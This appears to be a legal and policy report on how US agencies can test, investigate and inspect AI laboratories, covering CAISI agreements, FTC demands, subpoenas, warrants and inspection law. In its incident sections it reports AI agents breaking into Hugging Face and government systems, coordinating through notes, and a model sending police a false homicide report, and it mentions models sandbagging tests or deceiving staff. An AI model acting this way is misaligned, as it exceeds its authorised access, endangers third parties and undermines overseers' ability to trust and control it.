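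### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's agreements are older and better documented. CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI), but not with Meta.

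According to CAISI, developers frequently give it versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which they would not release to the public. Testers need these versions because a public model may refuse to help attack a power station, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have done it. CAISI looks mainly at abilities that bear on national security, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably compare a model's answers with secret information that the laboratories do not have.

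The total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 shows that the arrangement operates routinely. However, several of the evaluations may concern the same model, and the total does not indicate how long each one took or what the testers could see.

No statute requires a developer to sign an agreement with CAISI or entitles CAISI to a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The executive order gives the leading roles to the NSA, CISA and the Treasury, and only a consulting role to CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress make CAISI the lead evaluator.

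### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered the federal government to use for AI, which is why CAISI became CAISSI.) The signatories promised four layers of controls and audits, set out in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026):

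1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and that keep models from getting into systems they should not reach.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and fixes them if they do not.
3. An independent outside auditor that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the team and the auditor and receives their reports.

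The first layer covers training, which the executive order does not, so an auditor might learn about a model long before the NSA did. But the audit reports go only to the board. None of the four layers sends anything to the government, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Its main value to an investigator may be that it creates audit reports, which are easier to request by name than evidence scattered through petabytes of transcripts.

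Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who fought Anthropic over its contract; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators, AI companies and others. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

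The Force gives its members no new power to compel laboratories, but they already have some through their own agencies. Ferguson's agency was preparing demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. A laboratory that talks to the Force is therefore talking to people who could later require it to answer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, objects to the choice of Clayton and Michael in particular. He argues that it frames model safety as a matter for national security officials acting in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

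### What a test of a finished model leaves out

Testing by the NSA or CAISI can show very well what a particular model can do, but it leaves the other questions about the imaginary laboratory mostly open.

One reason is timing. The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so a model that the laboratory means to keep for itself has no date to count from. The developer could still ask whether such a model was covered, but it would have to raise the matter itself. Even a model intended for release may have been in use inside the company for months. OpenAI's researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents being used to test an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. That model was still unreleased in August, according to Nolan, so a review in the 30 days before its launch would have started at least two months after the first notes.

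One reported provision does affect internal deployment. Axios' sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan reads "employees" as the developer's own staff, and notes that many earlier proposals overlooked internal use. If that reading is right, the framework briefly restricts internal deployment just before release, when much of the internal work may already be over. Officials would still not learn from it what the staff had been doing with the model.

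Training methods are also hard to see from outside. A tester can find that a new model is much better at mathematics than the last one, but usually can't tell whether the improvement came from more computing, better data or a new technique. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face "more probing questions" about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Officials could learn a lot from a cooperative laboratory's answers, but they couldn't check them independently unless the laboratory also gave them access to its records.

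Tests of behaviour are less mature than tests of ability. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right result, and only a record of its steps would reveal the mistake. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

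These agreements would reveal very little about the laboratory's secret code-breaking project. If three researchers had already used the model to weaken an encryption method, their result would be in their notes and transcripts, and the NSA could test the model for the full 30 days without finding it.

### The case for asking nicely

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that it already works. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models for testing before release since 2024 without a new law. It endorses a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which laboratories would show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. Officials could start at once and adjust the terms as the technology changed, while a statute might take years to pass and be out of date by then.

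Officials probably get more from developers that trust them. A model without safeguards is dangerous and commercially valuable, and a developer might be much less forthcoming with one if it expected the testers to fine it. The exchange also combines the laboratory's knowledge of its model with the government's knowledge of real threats. OpenAI has pressed officials to preserve CAISI's role, which suggests that at least one large developer finds the testing useful. The James Madison Institute also worries that a compulsory checkpoint would become a political weapon for the next president.

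Critics reply that a laboratory can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The big companies have cooperated so far. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

The laboratories' wish to cooperate comes partly from government pressure. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, although Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the department. An official called this "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework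 voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes largely the same criticism.

Critics find the system both too weak and too coercive, and both can be true, because this kind of pressure gets known models tested but does little to reveal unknown research. A laboratory would take a serious risk by refusing to show officials a model they had heard about and wanted to see, but much less of a risk by not mentioning a project they had never heard of.

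### Secret terms

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked for its release, according to Semafor. The administration has said it is still working with industry to implement the framework. The National Cyber Director's office wrote in its 30 October letter to Protect Democracy that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

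There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. De Mooy accepts this, and agrees that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle. But she points out that the thresholds in export rules, such as encryption key length, have long been public, while the methods of assessment stayed classified. The government could likewise publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long it may last, what happens when the time runs out and how a developer can appeal. Publishing the appeals procedure, at least, seems unlikely to help an enemy.

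### CAISI's independence

CAISI's job also used to include publishing results. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop issuing public assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. The Commerce Department had already removed the announcement of the May agreements within a week, without explanation, as Reuters found in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

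It has also lost two directors. The White House pushed out one, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

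Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Neither report gives an example of this happening, but with publication stopped, outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did. They could not rely on a developer's own test results as a check, because the developer also has a stake in them.

The administration says it had trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISSI's leaders closer to decision-makers. A senior Commerce official added that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. Some outsiders think the move could bring CAISSI more attention and money, and it could use both, since its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions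 about CAISSI, and pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI's risks that Trump has commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

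## What can prosecutors and regulators force a laboratory to hand over?

Prosecutors and regulators have five main ways to get records from an unwilling laboratory, and the more forceful ones generally require stronger evidence. The FTC can demand documents on fairly slight suspicion, while FBI agents must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime before searching an office.

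### Civil investigative demands

Under 15 U.S.C. 57b-1, the FTC can require documents, physical objects, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone who may have information about an unfair or deceptive practice. The recipient need not be a suspect, so a cloud company or an outside tester can get a demand. A commissioner must sign the demand, but no judge reviews it beforehand. It must state the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may have broken.

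If a company objects, courts apply the test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which arose after the FTC told salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. It added that agencies may check whether a company is obeying the law even if their only motive is "official curiosity".

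This test is easy to meet, but the subject must still fall within the agency's authority. Code-breaking research does not in itself deceive or harm consumers, so the FTC would need a consumer-protection reason to ask the imaginary laboratory about it, such as a suspicion that the laboratory was using customers' private conversations for the research after promising not to.

A company that wants to resist an FTC demand has at most 20 days, unless the FTC grants more, to file a petition to limit or quash it. The petition goes to the FTC itself, so one from Anthropic or OpenAI would go partly to the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who began the investigation of both companies. If the petition fails and the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the court. Companies rarely succeed by arguing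 that a demand is too much work, because they have to show that complying would seriously disrupt their business.

Courts sometimes block a demand that looks like retaliation. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, because it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. The FTC appealed.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act separately allows the FTC to demand reports for general studies with no law enforcement purpose. In October 2026 the FTC used this power to ask nine companies how they set personalised prices. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) notes that the orders' definition of a document includes material in ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools. Researchers at an AI laboratory do much of their work by talking to a model, so the same definition would cover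 a large part of the laboratory's research.

### Subpoenas from state attorneys general

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws. California's attorney general can use section 11180 and the following sections of the Government Code, and courts there apply roughly the Morton Salt test. If a company refuses to comply, the attorney general asks a state court for an order, and a company that defies the order is in contempt.

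OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California can enforce a subpoena against them in its own courts. Alabama might first have to show that its courts have power over a company based elsewhere, though it would probably succeed if the company had many customers in Alabama. States can also act together. On 12 June 2026 OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of 42 attorneys general. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that the subpoena covered topics including advertising, health data, children, the company's deep learning models and their tendency to flatter users.

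### Grand jury subpoenas

A federal grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether to charge someone with a serious crime. In practice, the prosecutor chooses which records to subpoena. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) that a judge must reject a relevance objection unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the category of material will produce information relevant to the general subject of the investigation. This is difficult for a company to prove, especially as it may not know what the subject is.

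A prosecutor does not need probable cause to issue a grand jury subpoena, because the grand jury's job is to find out whether probable cause exists. According to *Morton Salt*, a grand jury can even investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

The company can ask a judge to cancel a subpoena that is unreasonable or oppressive. If it loses and still refuses, the judge can fine it for every day of delay. A person who refuses can go to jail until they comply, for up to 18 months. A company usually has to be held in contempt before it can appeal, which discourages appeals.

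Grand jury proceedings are secret, so prosecutors generally need a court order to share what they learn there with the FTC for a civil case. The FTC can share the material it collects with federal and state law enforcement agencies if they promise to keep it confidential. What a laboratory gives the FTC may therefore be used in a later criminal case.

### Search warrants

To get a federal search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, an agent or prosecutor must show a judge probable cause, which means a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. The warrant must describe what the officers may take. The company need not be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a search of a student newspaper for photographs of people who had attacked police officers.

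The company can't refuse a search warrant. If staff don't let officers in, the officers can break down the door, and destroying files to prevent their seizure is a crime. The company can go to court afterwards to get its property back, and a defendant can ask the judge to exclude the evidence at trial.

Location complicates searches of AI laboratories. A judge in San Francisco can't normally authorise a search of a data center in Texas, so agents would need a second warrant from a judge there. The data center may also hold other companies' data.

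Rule 41 lets officers copy or take whole storage devices and sort through them later, so they often leave with far more than the warrant covers. In 2004 federal agents had a warrant for the drug-test results of ten baseball players and took data on hundreds of people. The Ninth Circuit upheld orders to return the data on everyone else.

The imaginary laboratory is fairly safe from a warrant because code-breaking research is legal. Agents would need evidence of a crime, such as the use of its results to read other people's messages.

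### Orders to cloud providers

Officials can also go to the companies that rent computers to a laboratory. The main federal law, 18 U.S.C. 2703, dates from 1986 and sets different conditions for different information:

- With a subpoena, officials can learn who holds an account, how long they have had it, which types of service they use and how they pay.
- For more detailed records of use, prosecutors need a court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation.
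- For the contents of files and messages, they normally get a warrant based on probable cause.

Even basic account information would help an official check whether the imaginary laboratory had listed all its computing. The official could ask each large cloud company whether the laboratory had an account, and compare the answers with the laboratory's list. This would not find a cluster that the laboratory owned, or an account in another company's name.

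A federal warrant under this law is valid nationwide, so one judge can order Oracle or Amazon to produce data from any of their sites. A judge can also forbid the provider from telling its customer about the warrant. Twitter objected to such a gag order in 2023, when prosecutors wanted data from Donald Trump's account, and the court fined it $350,000 after it handed over the data three days late.

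A cloud provider can ask the judge to change or cancel an order for a laboratory's files, but the laboratory can't if it doesn't know about the order. Since 2017, the Justice Department has advised its prosecutors to ask the business customer, in this case the laboratory, directly when this would not endanger the investigation. Asking the laboratory is also more practical if it encrypts its files and keeps the keys, because the cloud provider then has nothing readable to hand over.

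### What a laboratory may withhold

A company, unlike a person, has no right to refuse to give evidence against itself. The Supreme Court established this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) it held that an employee who keeps company records must produce them even if they incriminate the employee personally. The research director at the imaginary laboratory would have to hand over an embarrassing log, but she could refuse to explain it if the explanation might incriminate her. Prosecutors could then get a court order requiring her to talk if they promised not to use her words against her.

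A laboratory may withhold confidential conversations with its lawyers about legal advice, and most documents it prepares for a lawsuit. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended the protection for legal advice to what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers. The laboratory may therefore withhold what an engineer told its lawyers, but the FTC can still ask the engineer what happened.

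Copying a lawyer into emails about an incident does not protect them from disclosure. After hackers broke into the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report on the break-in from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have needed much the same report for its business anyway. A court could easily order a laboratory to hand over a review of its AI agents' misbehaviour for the same reason.

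A laboratory usually has to produce trade secrets as well. It marks them as confidential, and the law restricts what officials may do with them. Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The FTC Act also exempts material the agency obtains in its investigations from public records requests. But section 1905 does not apply to state officials, who follow their own states' rules, so a laboratory that answers several state attorneys general has to consider each state's rules. The penalties also apply only after a disclosure, when a competitor may already have the laboratory's training method.

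### False statements and missing records

Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, lying to a federal official about something that matters to the government's work is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the speaker is not under oath. If the imaginary laboratory's director told a visiting FBI agent that there was only one training run when she knew of another, she might commit a felony, even though she could legally have declined to talk to the agent. The lie could then help the agent get a warrant.

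Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 1519, even if the investigation has not started. The prosecutor must prove intent, so a laboratory that deletes all transcripts after 30 days to save storage does not violate section 1519. But it must stop deleting relevant transcripts once it expects an investigation.

The best precedent for AI laboratories may be the prosecution of Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan. In November 2016 he testified to the FTC about an earlier data breach. Ten days later he learned that hackers had stolen data again, on 57 million people. He had Uber pay the hackers $100,000, had them sign nondisclosure agreements, and did not tell the FTC. A San Francisco jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the agency and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation.

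### Logs, weights and seized disks

A laboratory could obey an order completely and still leave investigators with little understanding of its work, because there may be too much material to read. Altman's "petabytes" of agent logs are an example. One petabyte of plain text is about 170 trillion words, which would take one person more than five million working years to read. Investigators could use AI to read it, but at one dollar per million tokens (the word fragments that AI suppliers charge for), a single pass would cost about $250 million, more than half of the FTC's entire 2024 budget of about $426 million.

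Investigators therefore have to search or sample. In the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the court ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million of its tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. A sample that size is very good for estimating how often ChatGPT repeats newspaper articles, but sampling is much less useful for finding something rare. If one transcript in a million concerned code-breaking, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 99% chance of including none. Searching for keywords would work better, provided the researchers had used the words investigators expected.

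Model weights are compact enough to copy but too dangerous to leave in an evidence room. Civil courts already handle secret source code by having the other side's experts read it on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room at the office of the owner or its lawyers. OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement for its training data in the copyright case. In November 2024 the publishers' lawyers complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased a week of the lawyers' work from one of the machines. The lawyers did not think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change they had requested. But the episode shows the risk of examining evidence on equipment that the company controls.

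Officers who seize disks may not be able to read them. Engineers often split a large model's weights across many machines, so one disk might hold a meaningless fragment. Even a complete set needs the right software and a lot of chips to run. The transcripts will be full of project names that only the staff understand, and a warrant does not oblige the staff to explain anything. Officers may bring experts, but many of the best qualified work for the laboratory or its competitors. Prosecutors would probably do better with grand jury subpoenas, which require the laboratory to find the files and can also require the people who understand them to testify.

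### The incidents on government websites

In late September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several government websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. OpenAI said the agents read public information but did not obtain SEC passwords, private data or accounts (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agents also reportedly tried to break into the Department of Education's website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). An OpenAI agent reportedly got into an Australian health department's system without permission (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*).

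In July one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, which the company revealed in October. Anthropic's agents also tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). It is odd to group these incidents with a break-in. The false report did not require any hacking, but it could have sent armed officers to somebody's house.

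### The federal investigation

The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September. The investigation now focuses mainly on the incidents, but Ferguson began it before OpenAI disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands cover marketing materials as well as security incidents and safeguards. The marketing materials could be very important legally, because a company that advertised its models as safe while its own logs recorded repeated break-ins might have deceived its customers, and the FTC routinely pursues that kind of deception.

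On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its plans to sell shares, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it has not named. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, says the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. This is possible, given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the spokesperson did not say whether OpenAI's executives received the same demand. By early November the FTC had given no date for the testimony and announced no action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

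The investigation also includes METR, the non-profit evaluator that both companies had used to analyse incidents with their agents. METR sells no chatbot to consumers, so the FTC is more likely to be interested in it as a witness than as a suspect. It may have notes, transcripts and drafts that the FTC could compare with what the companies hand over.

### The state investigations

California was already investigating the Hugging Face incident when it served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, and invites anyone with information to come forward. The invitation may matter as much as the subpoena, because an employee can mention a project that nobody in the attorney general's office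 knew to ask about. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information, had strengthened its safeguards and had notified affected organisations (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

Florida has gone furthest, with a criminal investigation into the help that ChatGPT allegedly gave the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. On 21 April the state subpoenaed OpenAI for policies and training materials, going back to March 2024, on threats by users and on reporting crimes, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Uthmeier Expands OpenAI Probe Over FSU Shooting, Now Criminal* (2026). On 1 June the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued OpenAI and Altman for deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn and creating a public nuisance. A federal judge returned that case to the state courts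 in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

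Whatever happens to the injunction, the lawsuit gives Florida another way to get evidence. Each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. A separate group of eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October over ChatGPT's effects on minors can do the same.

### Intent and the hacking law

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030. Its central offences involve intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access permitted. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be prepared to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

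The law treats an AI agent as neither a person nor an employee, so when an agent does the hacking, prosecutors can't charge it or simply attribute its intentions to the company. They would have to find a human being who intended the break-in, and nobody at the laboratories told the agents to hack anyone, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current Act. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it.

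Ferguson has said that the logs show the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. This would not solve the prosecutors' problem, because an agent can follow an instruction to finish a task while using a method that nobody told it to use.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues that the first company whose agent broke into a system could say it had not known this was possible, but that after the third or fourth break-in, a laboratory running similar agents in similar conditions knows what may happen. This is a good argument for recklessness or negligence but a weaker one for intent, because knowing that some agent will probably break into something one day is different from intending a particular break-in. A prosecutor would have a much better case for intent if engineers had watched an agent enter somebody else's system and let it continue.

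Developers can still be liable under other laws. A victim can sue for negligence, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but no intent. The FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit allowed the agency to use this rule against a hotel chain whose poor security had let hackers steal guests' card details, even though the chain did not intend the thefts. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek an order that requires safeguards and regular outside assessments, often for 20 years. Officials could learn more about a laboratory from such an order than from a single criminal case.

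The intent problem also affects which evidence officials can get. If the break-in was probably not a crime, a judge may refuse a search warrant. A grand jury could still subpoena records of what the engineers knew, because whether anyone committed a crime depends on that knowledge.

### Does disclosure invite investigation?

Much of what investigators know about the incidents comes from the companies. OpenAI reviewed its logs, notified the affected organisations and published its findings, and it now faces demands from the FTC and several states. Florida's motion for an injunction quotes the industry's own warnings. Altman and others had said that governments should help make AI development safe, and Uthmeier presented the motion as an answer to their "cry for help". A laboratory's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it should publish shorter reviews and vaguer warnings in future.

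There are good replies to this. The FTC's investigation began before the first major disclosure, so disclosure can't have been its only cause. Both companies also delayed telling some of those affected, according to an Ars Technica report cited by Infobae, and investigating a firm for disclosing late gives other firms a reason to disclose early. The victim of a break-in may also find out without being told, and the breach that Uber's security chief concealed did eventually come to light.

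The worry is more serious when no one outside the laboratory is harmed. A laboratory that finds a model has been deceiving employees can keep this to itself with little risk that anyone will notice. The worry also applies to outside evaluators such as METR, which depend on laboratories for access. Laboratories may be less willing to grant it if the evaluators' notes can end up with the FTC.

The federal government already rewards disclosure in other settings. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA have usually avoided a penalty, although crimes and accidents are excluded. The Justice Department's Criminal Division offers not to prosecute many companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and repair the damage. A similar rule for AI incidents could protect a laboratory that reported within a few days and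 preserved its logs, while leaving victims free to sue.

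## Can officials inspect a laboratory without suspecting a crime?

Health inspectors can look at a restaurant's kitchen without suspecting a crime. This is an administrative inspection, an official visit to check compliance with rules. Congress could authorize federal officials to inspect AI laboratories on the same basis, but it has passed no such law for AI research. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, could visit the imaginary laboratory's data center to look for dangerous wiring, but would have no reason to read the training logs.

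### When a business can insist on a warrant

Seattle convicted Norman See for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that the Fourth Amendment protects the private parts of business premises as well as homes.

An OSHA inspector came to inspect Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. When the owner learned that nobody had complained and that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process, he refused to let the inspector in. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant, but that OSHA could get one without evidence that he was breaking the rules. OSHA had to show only that the visit met reasonable standards for choosing workplaces to inspect. A judge can issue such a warrant without telling the business,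 so the inspector can still come back unannounced. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, OSHA obtained one for a steel plant in Alabama in 1983 by describing how its inspection plan had selected the plant.

This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal search warrant. Suppose Congress told the Commerce Department to inspect every large AI laboratory once a year. If the imaginary laboratory turned the inspector away, the inspector could ask a judge for a warrant by showing the law and the schedule, and would not need to know anything about code-breaking. Without such a law, the judge would have no standards for assessing the request.

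### The exception for closely regulated industries

Some businesses can't insist on a warrant at all. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard and asked for its licence and its list of vehicles. The owner had neither, so they checked serial numbers and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search because junkyards were a closely regulated industry. In such an industry, officials may inspect without a warrant on three conditions:

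1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the rules work.
3. The law gives the owner an adequate substitute for a warrant, by making clear that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

An AI laboratory would probably meet the first condition, since its models can affect national security. The second is open to dispute. Surprise matters because staff could delete transcripts or move model weights within minutes, but a laboratory could reply that a warrant issued without notice would preserve the surprise. The third condition is not met today because no inspection law sets the limits.

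A court would probably not reach those conditions, because it would first have to find that AI research is closely regulated. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries, which EFF, a digital rights group, lists as distributing alcohol, selling guns, mining and running a junkyard. It found that hotels posed no comparable risk to the public and that most of the rules they followed applied to many other businesses too. AI laboratories may well pose a comparable risk, but like hotels they operate mainly under general laws, in their case on consumer protection, privacy and hacking.

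The exception may be wider in practice than *Patel* suggests. In *Killgore*, the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court whose decisions bind federal courts in San Francisco, treated massage businesses as closely regulated even after *Patel*, according to the legal research service Midpage. An industry also does not need a long history of regulation to qualify. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about a quarry, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that such a requirement would exempt new and dangerous industries, and gave nuclear power as an example. The same reasoning could apply to AI.

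### What an inspection law would have to contain

The mining law in *Dewey* is probably a better model for AI than the junkyard law. It requires at least four inspections of every underground mine each year and sets out the safety standards that inspectors enforce. If an owner refuses entry, the government must go to court instead of forcing its way in.

An AI law would similarly have to define which laboratories it covered, preferably through a licence or registration, and state how often inspectors could come and which records they could examine. It would also have to cover rented computers. Otherwise, inspectors who could enter OpenAI's offices in San Francisco might still have to negotiate with Oracle for access to the computers OpenAI rents from it in Texas.

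Congress could also do without the exception and let laboratories object to a demand before complying. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, Little reads *Patel* as requiring this for most inspection programmes. The Court suggested that police could serve a hotel with an administrative subpoena and, if they suspected tampering, guard the register until a neutral official had heard any objection. At an AI laboratory, officials could instead order staff to stop deleting transcripts and to deposit a copy with a neutral custodian. The delay would then do little harm to the investigation.

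### Looking from the air

Officials don't need permission to look at a data center from above. In the 1970s Dow Chemical refused the Environmental Protection Agency a second inspection of its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan, so the agency hired an aerial photographer. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that taking the photographs was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Court noted that the agency had used an ordinary mapping camera, and said that using more sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellites, might require a warrant.

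Satellite images are now an ordinary commercial product. Epoch AI uses them to estimate the size of data centers, partly by counting the cooling units on the roofs. Officials could do the same, and might well find a building that a laboratory had left off its list. But the images would not show what the chips inside were doing.

### The power to ask under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, is the closest thing to a general inspection power over AI laboratories. It allows the President to require information and reports from "any person", take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" (50 U.S.C. 4555, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*).

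Officials may use this power only for the Act's purposes, which include studying whether American industry can support national defence. An official conducting such a study of AI and cyber warfare could reasonably ask the imaginary laboratory whether it did code-breaking research. Willfully refusing a lawful demand is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large laboratory, but the prison sentence might deter its research director.

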